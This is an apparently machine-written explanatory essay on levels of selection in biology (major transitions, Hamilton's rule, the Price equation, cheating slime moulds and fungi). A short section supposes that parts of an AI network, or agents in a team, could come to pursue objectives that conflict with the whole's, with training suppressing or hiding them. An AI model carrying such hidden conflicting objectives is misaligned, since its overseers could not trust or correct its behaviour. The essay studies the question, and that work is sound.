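# Levels of selection and the suppression of conflict inside organisms, insect colonies and AI systems

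## Parts, wholes and the major transitions in evolution

The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled organisms that lived and reproduced on their own. Natural selection favored lineages of those ancestors that survived better or divided faster, as it does in bacteria today. Yet nearly every cell in a human body belongs to a line that ends when the body dies. Skin, liver and nerve cells support the few cells that become eggs or sperm, and mostly do not compete to become eggs or sperm themselves. Evolutionary theory has to explain why they cooperate in this way. The same question arises for genes that share a genome, and for worker ants that raise their mother's offspring but have none of their own.

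Biologists discuss such cases in terms of levels of selection. A level is a kind of unit (gene, cell, organism, group) whose differences in reproduction drive an evolutionary change. When smaller units (parts) make up a larger one (a whole), selection can act on both at once, and its effects at the two levels can conflict. For example, a cell that divides without restraint leaves more descendants than its neighbours for a while, but the resulting cancer may kill the body.

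### Selection at several levels

According to *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), natural selection needs only three things: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and these differences must pass at least partly from parent to offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes this summary as perhaps the most cited of its kind. The conditions do not refer to organisms, and they do not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

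Even bare molecules can meet the conditions for natural selection. In experiments that Lewontin describes, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA into a solution with a copying enzyme and the building blocks of RNA, and faster-copying mutants took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Without the chemical, both the original RNA and the mutant doubled in number every minute. With it, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0 minutes.

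Since cells contain genes and bodies contain cells, selection can act at several levels at once. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the cell fluid of the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies at the expense of the normal particle. Moulds that carry only the mutant die. Selection among particles favours the mutant, selection among moulds favours the normal form, and the two balance. In house mice, selection acts at three levels. Male carriers pass certain gene variants to more than half of their offspring (meiotic drive), but mice with two copies die or are sterile, and a small population goes extinct if every mouse in it has two copies of a variant that causes sterility.

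Lewontin also counted wound repair and tumour growth as selection among cells. After an injury, some cell types multiply faster than others until the repair is complete. Tumour cells keep multiplying because the feedback that should slow them has failed.

As Lewontin conceded, there was very little direct evidence in 1970 for selection above or below the level of the organism. In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) judges that such evidence is now plentiful. He points to the stretches of DNA in all organisms that copy themselves within or between genomes, and to the defences that suppress them. He also points to the many bacteria that kill themselves when a virus infects them, which is hard to explain except by the benefit to the surrounding population.

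Lewontin's argument took for granted that genes are nested in cells and cells in bodies. Okasha argues in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that this nesting shouldn't be treated as background, because the earliest living things had no such structure and it must therefore have evolved.

### The major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the field its framework in 1995. They identified a small number of major transitions, and noticed that in many of them, units that could previously reproduce independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Their original list of eight, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives in full, was broader than this pattern and included the origin of sex and the passage from RNA to DNA and protein. Okasha would drop those two entries, along with the genetic code and human language, because they don't involve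 free-living units joining to form a new one. The remaining transitions more plausibly belong to a single category.

David Queller distinguished two types of major transition. In a fraternal transition, the parts are relatives, often of the same species and much alike, as when a cell divides and its daughters stay attached. In an egalitarian transition, the parts are unrelated and usually have different abilities.

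| New whole | Parts that once reproduced independently | Type | Selection that persists among the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Self-copying molecules | Egalitarian | DNA that copies itself around the genome |
| Eukaryotic cell (the complex cell of animals, plants and fungi) | Two unrelated microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion | Egalitarian | Mitochondrial genes that stop a plant making pollen |
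| Multicellular body | Single cells | Fraternal | Cancers |
| Insect colony with queens and workers | Solitary insects | Fraternal | Workers that lay their own eggs |

The two types need different explanations. A cell that gives up reproduction to help an identical neighbour still passes on its genes through that neighbour. An unrelated microbe can't pass on its genes this way, so each partner in an egalitarian union must itself gain from it. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) explain in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that the order of events also differs. Relatives usually form a group first and divide the labour later, whereas partners from different species can bring separate abilities from the start.

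How often transitions happen depends on what one counts. Multicellularity has arisen at least 25 times by the reckoning of Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, but most of those origins produced loose groups whose cells can still live alone. Koonin considers egalitarian transitions more common than fraternal ones, because every mutually beneficial partnership between species qualifies. West and colleagues are much stricter. They ask two things of a group before they call it a new individual:

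- **Mutual dependence:** the parts can no longer reproduce outside the group.
- **Negligible conflict:** the parts have so little to gain at one another's expense that the group can pass for a single organism.

Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the more specialised termites pass both tests. Social aphids fail the first, since their breeding females can manage without soldiers, but pass the second. *Melipona* bees pass the first, because colony members cannot live apart, but fail the second, because 5–14% of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Slime moulds, whose cells crawl together to form a stalk and spores when food runs out, fail both tests. Human societies and the partnership between peas or beans and their root bacteria also fail both. Groups can therefore cooperate a great deal without having made a major transition.

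West and colleagues treat the tests as matters of degree. Some conflict among genes and among cells survives in every animal and plant, so what matters in practice is whether it is small enough to ignore. Koonin describes selection on the parts after a transition as "partially suppressed but not eliminated".

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Much of the theory depends on relatedness, written *r*, which measures how much more likely another individual is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene variant. It is 1 between clones, 0.5 between full siblings in most animals, 0.25 between half-siblings, and 0 between individuals no more alike than expected by chance.

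W. D. Hamilton used it to work out when a gene variant for helping others can spread. If the helper gives up *C* offspring and the recipient has *B* more as a result, the variant spreads when

*rB* > *C*.

If an animal gives up two offspring and a full sibling raises five more as a result, *rB* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds the two offspring lost, so helping spreads. If the recipient is a half-sibling, *rB* falls to 1.25 and helping dies out. Between clones, three extra offspring would be enough.

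A worker in an insect colony can raise siblings instead of her own offspring. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) states that selection favours helping when the number of extra siblings, multiplied by the worker's relatedness (*r*) to siblings, exceeds the number of lost offspring, multiplied by her *r* to offspring. If her mother has mated with only one male, both *r* values are 0.5 and cancel out, so selection favours helping when the worker adds more siblings than the offspring she gives up. In ants, bees and wasps, an unusual system of inheritance makes *r* 0.75 for sisters and 0.25 for brothers, but the average is still 0.5.

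Strictly, the *r* in the rule is relatedness at the gene that causes the behaviour, and the average over the genome is only a proxy for it. Howe and colleagues stress that two cells of one body may therefore be identical in almost every gene but have zero relatedness at the site of a new mutation that only one of them carries. If the mutation makes its cell divide faster, selection among the cells favours it however closely they match elsewhere in the genome.

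Hamilton's rule specifies when helping will evolve, but not whether the helpers and those they help share the same interests in other respects. A large enough benefit can make helping worthwhile between half-siblings, even though each would still do better if its own side of the family did the breeding. West and colleagues therefore argue that a larger benefit cannot make up for low relatedness on the way to a major transition.

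### Potential and actual conflict

Two parties can have opposed interests without visibly struggling. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, start from an outcome that both parties can affect, such as how much food a mother gives her young. Potential conflict exists when selection acting through one party's genes would push the outcome in one direction and selection acting through the other party's genes would push it in the opposite direction. In the Price equation, a general formula for selection, the two covariances between fitness and the outcome then have opposite signs. The conflict becomes actual when the parties have evolved to push the outcome in these opposing directions and do so, often harming both.

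Bourke gives an example of a potential conflict that does not become an actual one. When a queen ant, bee or wasp has mated with several males, her workers are a mixture of full sisters and half-sisters. Each worker would pass on more of her genes by favouring full sisters when rearing new queens, but workers don't do this because they cannot reliably tell full sisters from half-sisters. Lack of power can also prevent conflict. A larva that would do better as a queen becomes a worker if the adults control its food. In other colonies conflict does break out, and workers eat one another's eggs, a form of policing, or even kill the queen.

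Opposed effects are poor evidence of opposed interests, so some things that look like conflict fall outside the definition. A cheetah that builds more muscle has fewer resources left for its brain, but no gene gains from a bad compromise between the two. Bourke says the same of the balance between a body's upkeep and its reproduction. As long as body cells and reproductive cells are clones, the same balance is best for both, so this is a trade-off. There is also no conflict when one gene overshoots the best value of a trait and a second gene corrects it, because selection would move both towards the same value.

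### In what sense a part has an aim

Biologists speak of what a gene "wants" or a cell is "trying" to do. The National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2007) treats this kind of purpose as a metaphor, like natural selection, in which no one does the selecting. Saying that a gene aims at its own transmission literally means that variants with better transmission replaced variants with worse, and that the gene's present effects are the accumulated result. *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (Patten, Schenkel and Ågren, 2023) describes growing recognition that genes and cells can have agendas in this sense, just as whole organisms can. Component-level agency is the degree to which a part behaves this way.

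The degree depends on history, as cancer shows. Howe and colleagues argue that tumour cells differ from an egg-laying worker bee, for example, because the bee's behaviour evolved through selection over many generations, while a tumour's evolution starts afresh in each patient and ends with the patient's death. Conditions inside a tumour also change too quickly for selection to keep favouring the same traits. Tumour cells evolve simple adaptations, such as a greater tendency to spread, but nothing as intricate as an eye. A few cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams support the argument, because they pass from one animal to the next and have adaptations for avoiding the host's defences.

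West and colleagues say that if conflict inside a group is negligible, one may treat the group as a single agent whose aim is to maximise its own reproduction, which is far easier than keeping track of trillions of cells. This may work for some of a group's traits but not others. A colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* acts as a unit when it forages or clears refuse, but its queen and workers are in conflict over how many males and females to raise. Okasha describes a major transition as a shift of agency from the parts to the whole, and allows that the shift can stop partway. For example, there is a good case for calling a honeybee colony an organism, but it seems odd to deny that a single bee is one too.

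A part of a larger whole may keep an ability it no longer uses. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers have working ovaries and can lay eggs that develop into males. They seldom do so while a queen is present, as *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* notes. The colony suppresses their reproduction but leaves the ability intact, so workers may reproduce again if circumstances change. Mitochondria, by contrast, descend from a free-living bacterium but can no longer reproduce outside a cell under any circumstances. Even so, they can still be in conflict with the rest of the organism. In most plants, mitochondria are inherited through the mother, and some carry genes that shut down pollen production to their own benefit.

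Liver cells differ from both. They keep the ability to divide because the body needs it for repairs, and they stay restrained in the long run because a clone gains nothing by outgrowing its fellow clones. The ability is dangerous because a mutation can remove that restraint.

Suppressing selfish behaviour can eventually remove the tendency to attempt it. West and colleagues report that honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs so efficiently that selection now favours workers that do not try to lay. The reproductive organs seem to disappear much later, if at all. Bourke notes that few ant lineages have workers without ovaries, and that bumblebee workers still have the organ for storing sperm. Hardly anyone has studied why parts lose such capacities. West and colleagues suggest that specialists work more efficiently without them, and that small populations of microbes living inside a host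 lose useful genes by chance.

### The question for AI systems

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a large number of simple, connected units. Adjustable numbers called parameters set the strength of the connections, and training changes these numbers. In the basic method, a formula called the loss measures how far the system's output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all the changes together, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a person or program gives the results a score called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

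Loss and reward usually measure how well the whole system performs. A cluster of units inside a network has no score of its own and leaves no offspring, so Lewontin's conditions may not apply to it. They may apply more readily to AI agents that work in a team and that developers copy or discard. In either case, a part could come to behave as if it had an objective that conflicts with that of the whole. Selecting or training the whole might then suppress the objective, remove the capacity to pursue it, or leave both in place wherever they did not worsen the score.

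## Measuring selection within and between groups

To tell whether selection on a whole is stronger than selection among its parts, biologists have to express both in the same units. They usually use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. He had previously worked in chemistry on the Manhattan Project, in science journalism and in computing at IBM (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*).

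### Deriving the Price equation

Frank (2012) derives the Price equation in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The derivation starts with a population of parents and a numerical trait, *z*. Type *i* makes up a fraction *qᵢ* of the population and has trait value *zᵢ* and fitness *wᵢ*, which here means offspring per parent. Average fitness is *w̄*, so the offspring of type *i* make up a fraction *qᵢ*′ = *qᵢwᵢ*/*w̄* of the next generation. Their average trait value, *zᵢ*′, may differ from their parents' by Δ*zᵢ* = *zᵢ*′ − *zᵢ*.

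The change in the population's average trait value is

Δ*z̄* = Σ*qᵢ*′*zᵢ*′ − Σ*qᵢzᵢ*.

Adding and subtracting Σ*qᵢ*′*zᵢ* gives

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*qᵢ*′ − *qᵢ*)*zᵢ* + Σ*qᵢ*′Δ*zᵢ*.

The sum on the left is the change that occurs because some types leave more offspring than others. The sum on the right is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents. Replacing *qᵢ*′ with its definition and multiplying by *w̄* gives the usual form:

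*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

E stands for the average over the population. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with high trait values tend to have more offspring. Gardner defines selection as the covariance and assigns everything else, such as mutation, to transmission.

Nothing in the derivation requires type *i* to be a kind of individual. It can also be a group, as in *The Price equation program* (2018). Let *pᵢ* be the share of cooperators in group *i*, *wᵢ* the average fitness of its members and Δ*pᵢ* the change in the share inside the group. Then

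*w̄*Δ*p̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ*Δ*pᵢ*).

The covariance now measures selection between groups. The other term is the average change inside groups, weighted by each group's number of offspring. If offspring always resemble their parents, this change comes entirely from selection among group members. Frank points out that one can apply the equation again inside each group, then inside each member, and so on through every level.

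If groups differ in size, each has to count in proportion to its membership, or the within-group and between-group terms will not add up to the total. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a simulation study of how groups come to manage shared resources, weights its groups this way.

### An example with two groups

Suppose two groups have ten members each. Cooperators help everyone in their group, themselves included, but have fewer offspring than the defectors in their group, who don't help. If *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, each defector has 1 + 3*p* offspring and each cooperator has 0.5 + 3*p*. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

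| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| All offspring | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 23.2 (0.773) | 2.2 (0.147) | 25.4 (0.564) |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups because each defector has half an offspring more than a cooperator in the same group. Their share of the whole population still rises because most cooperators live in the productive group and most defectors live in the other.

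The average fitness of members is 3.0 in group A, 1.5 in group B and 2.25 overall. The between-group covariance is the average of 3.0 × 0.80 and 1.5 × 0.20, which is 1.35, minus 2.25 × 0.50, which is 1.125, giving +0.225. Within the groups, the share of cooperators falls by 0.0267 in A and 0.0533 in B. Multiplying each change by the group's fitness gives −0.08 in both cases, so the within-group term, which is their average, is −0.08. The two terms sum to 0.145, and dividing by the mean fitness of 2.25 gives the observed rise of 0.064 in the overall share of cooperators.

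Now suppose that each group produces as many offspring as before but divides them equally among its members, so that everyone in A has 3 offspring and everyone in B has 1.5. Cooperators then produce 24 of A's 30 offspring and 3 of B's 15, which is 27 of 45, or 0.60. The within-group term is now zero, and the gain is 0.225/2.25 = 0.10. Before the change, competition within the groups cancelled more than a third of the effect of selection between them.

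If the original groups stay separate and keep growing by the same rules, the overall share of cooperators rises to 0.62 in the second generation and 0.65 in the third, as group A's descendants come to make up most of the population. It then falls, eventually towards zero, because the groups no longer differ enough for selection between them to offset the defectors' gains inside group A. Equal division would prevent the fall, but the share would still rise no higher than 0.80, group A's own share. Selection between groups uses up the differences between them, so the gain can continue only if the groups re-form in a way that restores those differences.

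*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), from the same series as Frank's article, shows how much groups must differ for cooperation to spread. Let *r* be the fraction of the total variance in the trait that lies between groups. Selection between groups then has a weight of *r*, and selection within groups has a weight of 1 − *r*. In the example, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so *r* is 0.36. A group's average fitness rises by 2.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, and a cooperator has 0.5 fewer offspring than a defector in the same group. Cooperation therefore spreads when 2.5*r* > 0.5(1 − *r*), or when *r* is above one sixth.

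If groups of ten form at random from a large population, *r* is only 0.1 on average, and cooperation declines. To prevent this, cooperators must share groups more often than they would by chance, for instance because relatives stay near one another. With equal division, however, the cost on the right-hand side disappears, and even the differences between random groups are enough for cooperation to spread.

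### Counting members and counting groups

So far, a group's fitness has meant the average number of offspring per member, which biologists call multilevel selection 1 (MLS1). In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew this distinction in 1988.

The two counts can give opposite results. Suppose that group A's 30 offspring stay together, while group B's 15 split into three groups of five. A has done twice as well as B if we count individuals, but B has done three times as well as A if we count groups. The share of cooperators among individuals has risen from 0.50 to 0.564, but the average share per group has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.30.

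MLS1 is suited to explaining why a costly behaviour spreads among individuals that happen to live in groups, and *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* uses this kind of method. MLS2 requires groups that produce recognisable daughter groups, as bodies and honeybee colonies do. Having more cells does not make an elephant fitter than a mouse. In his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha argued that a major transition tends to begin with MLS1 and end with MLS2. Early on, living in a group affects how many offspring each cell leaves, and by the end the group itself reproduces.

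### When a group can pass for a single agent

Strong selection between groups doesn't guarantee that the groups will look designed for anything. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when a biologist may treat a group as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. They took from economics the idea of a maximising agent, which has a set of possible strategies and a function that scores each one. In their model the agent is the group, its strategy is its phenotype (its traits, including behaviour), and its score is its members' average expected number of offspring. A group is optimal if it has the highest possible score.

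Describing a group this way does not show that selection pushes it towards a higher score. For that, Gardner and Grafen looked for six links between the groups' scores and changes in gene frequency:

| Link | Clones | Competition fully repressed | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 2. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails |
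| 3. If all groups are equally suboptimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 4. If all groups are equally suboptimal, some rare new variant can spread | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 5. If groups differ in score, every gene changes by its covariance with relative score | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 6. If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

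The cooperators and defectors show why the links fail in ordinary groups. A group does best when all ten members cooperate and have 3.5 offspring each. But if every group is like that, a single defector arising in one of them has 3.7 offspring and its type spreads, so link 2 fails. The defector lowers its group's output, so if the group divided its offspring equally, each member would have only 3.25 and the defector's type would die out.

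In the repressed groups, members differ genetically but start with the same expected success, even if some turn out sterile. Link 4 fails there because a better group may need a particular combination of genotypes, which one new variant cannot produce. Link 6 depends on link 4, so it fails too. Clones avoid the problem because a single genotype determines what the whole group is like.

By this standard, cooperation in the two-group example is not a group adaptation, even though selection between groups made it spread. A colony with sterile workers isn't necessarily a superorganism, since the workers may still be in conflict with the queen over the sex ratio. Gardner and Grafen also conclude that policing and similar mechanisms cannot be group adaptations, because they have to be in place before a group can have adaptations.

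The 2009 model treats members as interchangeable, so it leaves out colonies of queens and workers, for which biologists first used the word "superorganism". *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies in which one queen does all the breeding. All six links hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. If workers' genes play a part, the queen must have some relatedness above zero to the workers, because otherwise she can't pass on the genes that make them good at their work. Twyman and Gardner think this helps to explain why queens in many established colonies could evolve to mate with several males.

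Few colonies meet the condition. Biologists have described one queen having a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay male eggs or a colony has several queens. Either would bring back selection within the colony, and all six links would then fail.

### Objections to the strict standard

Gardner and Grafen accept that no real group is entirely free of internal selection, but reply that the theory of adaptation in individual organisms makes a similar idealisation. That theory assumes that genes are passed on fairly, and it works well even though this isn't always true. They would apply the idea of group adaptation wherever within-group selection has a negligible effect, and they consider honeybee colonies a good candidate.

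The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson prefer a less strict standard, and would call a trait a group adaptation if it evolved because selection between groups dominated. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, takes this to mean more than half of the total selection. Cooperation in the example would qualify, with 0.225 between groups against 0.08 within them. Clarke traces the disagreement to two ideas of what an adaptation is. Gardner and Grafen think of something like a watch, whose parts all serve one purpose, while Sober and Wilson think of traits that selection favors at one level and opposes at another.

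The choice of definition also affects how one describes policing. Sober and Wilson argue that when punishing cheats puts the punisher at a disadvantage, it can evolve only through selection between groups and is therefore itself a group adaptation. Clarke observes that policing has to come before group adaptation only under Gardner and Grafen's definition. The looser standard is reasonable for explaining where a trait came from, but it is a poor guide to whether one can reason about the whole without considering its parts, because selection between groups can dominate while defectors still gain inside every group.

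Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, find that clonal groups and repressed groups are less alike than they seem. The result depends on whether "no gene changes in frequency" refers to the gene variants actually present or to any that could exist. Suppose one member of a clonal group receives more help than the rest and leaves more offspring. No existing variant becomes more common within the group, since all members carry the same ones, but a mutation unique to that member would. This can't happen in a repressed group, where all members have equal reproductive success, so repressed groups meet the condition better if it covers all possible variants.

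Clones come out ahead if only existing variants are considered. Okasha and Paternotte imagine a population with three kinds of four-member groups: AAAA, BBBB and AABB. Each group divides its offspring equally among its members, and the mixed groups do best. The groups differ in fitness, but neither A nor B changes in frequency, so link 5 fails. Okasha and Paternotte don't say which definition is better.

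They also object that too many groups meet the theorem's conditions for group adaptation. In 1966 the biologist George Williams contrasted a herd of fleet deer, which is fast because each deer is fast, with a fleet herd of deer, which would be fast as a herd. Clonal aphids that ignore one another satisfy Gardner and Grafen's conditions, but Williams would not have said they had any group adaptation.

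The Price equation has the same difficulty. Suppose that animals with good eyesight have two offspring and those with poor eyesight have one, whichever group they live in, and that good eyesight is distributed across the groups like cooperation in the example. The group with more sharp-sighted members produces more offspring, so the equation's term for selection between groups is positive even though no animal affects another.

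Okasha and Paternotte favour contextual analysis, a method that uses regression to separate the effect of an animal's own trait on its fitness from the effect of its group's composition. Both methods give the same total but divide it differently:

| | Cooperation | Eyesight |
|---|---|---|
| Price equation: between groups | +0.225 | +0.09 |
| Price equation: within groups | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Contextual analysis: group's composition | +0.27 | 0 |
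| Contextual analysis: individual's own trait | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| Total (mean fitness × change in share) | +0.145 | +0.25 |

Contextual analysis gives the intuitive answer for eyesight, but it has its own faults. It can detect group selection even when every group produces the same number of offspring, which Gardner and Grafen consider a serious defect. It also fails when groups consist of clones, because each individual's trait equals its group's average and no regression can separate their effects.

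### Kin selection and multilevel selection

In the early twentieth century, many biologists explained traits as being for the good of the species. According to Gardner, by mid-century they had realised that what is good for an individual can be bad for its group, and two rival explanations of altruism emerged. One was kin selection, which Hamilton's rule describes, and the other was group selection, in which altruism spreads because groups of altruists do better than other groups.

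Both explanations fit the two-group example. An individual's fitness is 1 − 0.5*z* + 3*p*, where *z* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. In Hamilton's rule, the cost is therefore 0.5 and the benefit is 3. Relatedness is the average *p* in a cooperator's group, 0.68, minus the average in a defector's group, 0.32, counting each individual as a member of its own group. The result, 0.36, equals the fraction of variance between groups. Cooperation spreads because 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, which exceeds 0.5. The threshold for relatedness is 0.5/3, again one sixth. Multiplying 1.08 and −0.5 by the total variance, 0.25, gives +0.27 and −0.125, the same figures as contextual analysis.

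Gardner concludes that kin and group selection are two descriptions of one process and that the long debate between them "had been largely over nothing". Many experts now agree that the two are mathematically equivalent, but Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues disagree, and argued against equivalence in 2012.

Clarke accepts the equivalence but thinks real differences remain, including the disputes over adaptation and policing. Sober and Wilson object that averaging across groups hides the mechanism. Cooperators have 2.54 offspring on average and defectors 1.96, but those figures don't show that cooperators do worse than their neighbours in every group. Okasha sees little need to choose between the two approaches when studying the major transitions, because one explains what the parts gained by joining together and the other explains how selection between wholes came to dominate selection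 within them.

If several ways of dividing up the total are correct, the level at which selection acts may be partly a matter of convention. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat has argued for a view of this kind. One can assign the same births and deaths to individuals or to groups, and some apparent differences between levels arise only from measuring fitness over different lengths of time. Frank also accepts more than one partition, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that conventions can be equally legitimate without being equally convenient. He adds that the "groups" in the equation need not correspond to anything in nature.

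But part of the answer is a matter of fact. Okasha and Paternotte insist that whether selection acts causally on groups doesn't depend on how people choose to use the phrase "group selection". In the example, a defector moved from group B to group A, which would then have 8 cooperators among 11 members, would have about 3.2 offspring instead of 1.6, whereas moving a sharp-sighted animal to another group would not change its number of offspring.

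### Accounting and prediction

Critics have called the Price equation empty because it follows from definitions alone and so can't be wrong. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. He thinks the equation is valuable because it defines selection.

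The Price equation does not predict what will happen next. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to changes in song, notes that both sides contain only information one already has, and that the covariances may differ in the next generation. Biologists call this limitation dynamical insufficiency.

In the example, the equation accounts exactly for the rise of cooperators from 0.50 to 0.564. In the next generation, their share will be about 0.54 if the offspring form new groups of ten at random, 0.62 if the two groups stay apart, and 0.82 if cooperators and defectors separate completely. Predicting which of these will occur requires a model of how groups form and who breeds in them, because the terms +0.225 and −0.08 don't contain that information. Frank replies to the critics that any exact restatement of evolutionary change has this limit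 until someone adds such assumptions.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the Price equation is a form of the product rule, which splits a change in a product into parts, and that related algebra underlies how gradient descent adjusts a neural network. The equation itself only describes a change. To call one of its terms the effect of selection on groups, one has to say what would have happened if the groups had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

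## How descent from one founder removes conflict

Selection on wholes is most effective when the wholes differ from one another and the parts inside each are alike. Groups whose members mix freely soon lose this pattern. Most animals restore it each generation by starting life as a single fertilised egg, and many insect colonies do something similar by starting from one mated pair.

### What a one-cell bottleneck does

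Suppose a mutation makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours but do less for the body. By the time the body reproduces, a tenth of the cells that can found offspring carry the mutation. If each offspring starts from 100 of these cells, chosen at random, almost every offspring gets about ten mutants, and only one in 38,000 gets none. The new bodies hardly differ, so selection between them has little effect, and the mutants continue to outgrow the other cells inside each body. If each offspring starts from one cell instead, a tenth of the offspring consist entirely of mutants and the rest have none. Reducing the number of founding cells from 100 to one therefore raises the share of the variation that lies between bodies from 1% to 100%.

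This sorting ends the mutants' advantage, because they live off the work of normal cells in a mixed body and a body made only of mutants has none. As Howe and colleagues explain, the mutation then has to compete through whole bodies, and bodies of uncooperative cells do badly against bodies of cooperative ones. Useful mutations benefit from the same sorting, because every cell of the offspring has them and their full effect on the body appears at once.

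All the cells of such a body carry the same genes until a new mutation occurs, so selection among them has no heritable differences to act on. Relatedness between them is 1, which reduces Hamilton's rule, *rB* > *C*, to *B* > *C*. A skin cell could pass on its genes by multiplying independently, but if it supports the cells that make eggs or sperm, they pass on the same genes. Only the total number of copies matters, so the skin cell gains nothing by reproducing at the body's expense.

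Some inherited human disorders come from mutations that spread among the father's sperm-producing stem cells. These cells divide throughout his life, and the mutations make them divide faster. Howe and colleagues report that the disorders rise more steeply with the father's age than the mutation rate alone would predict. The altered response to growth signals that helps the stem cell also disrupts development in the fetus, where every cell has the mutation. The bottleneck doesn't stop the mutants from spreading inside the father, but it makes their harm fall on the child as a whole, where selection can act against them.

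A bottleneck can arise without evolving as a defence against cheating. In snowflake yeast, a laboratory strain described in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, one mutation keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers, which produces branching clusters. Internal stress breaks the clusters apart, and because of how they branch, each fragment descends from a single cell.

### Cheating in bodies that form by aggregation

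The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms its body from single-celled amoebae that lived alone in the soil before gathering. About 20% of them die forming the stalk, which lifts the other 80%, the spores, to where they can disperse. Howe and colleagues report that relatedness among the gathering cells averages 0.98 in the wild, which is high enough for selection to favour dying in the stalk. However, when a strain meets another, it can still gain if more than its share of cells become spores.

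In 2011 Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested what happens when relatedness is much lower. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment and its genetic results. Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from one clone and grew each for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. In every round they mixed the spores thoroughly and spread a million of them on a fresh plate. A cell with a new mutation therefore nearly always had neighbours without it, so relatedness at the site of the mutation was close to zero even though the lines had begun as clones.

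By the end of the experiment, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in one line 69% could not. The ancestor had no such clones. When the experimenters mixed these clones with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the clones' share rose.

Walker and colleagues sequenced the lines and found changes to single DNA letters in 29 genes. The gene *grlG* had ten of these changes and five larger ones, while the other 28 genes had one each, which suggests that losing *grlG*'s function was an advantage. The non-fruiting mutants' advantage probably came from cheating rather than from better feeding during the single-celled stage, because they hardly increased in a parallel experiment that prevented the amoebae from forming bodies.

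Biologists have found no mutants of this kind in wild *D. discoideum*. One reason is high relatedness, which usually leaves the mutants among their own kind, where they can't make a fruiting body. The experiments in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* suggest another reason. Mixed bodies that contain cheats have shorter stalks and probably disperse their spores less well, so cheats are at a disadvantage even when they have partners to exploit.

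Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues had no matching lines with high relatedness for comparison. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) made that comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its threads fuse with those of neighbouring colonies, and nuclei then move between them. Eight lines could fuse. Another eight had a mutation that prevented fusion, so each colony contained only the descendants of its own spore. After 31 rounds, the lines that could not fuse produced about as many spores as their ancestor. Spore production had fallen in all eight fusing lines, on average to a third of the ancestor's.

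The decline came from mutants that contributed less to the growth of the shared colony. When they made up a tenth of the spores in a mixture with the ancestor, most of these mutants increased their share, mainly by reducing the ancestor's output and only slightly by raising their own. But after ten more rounds, seven of the eight fusing lines still contained cooperative types. In one line that Bastiaans and colleagues examined closely, the cheating mutants had an advantage only while they were rare.

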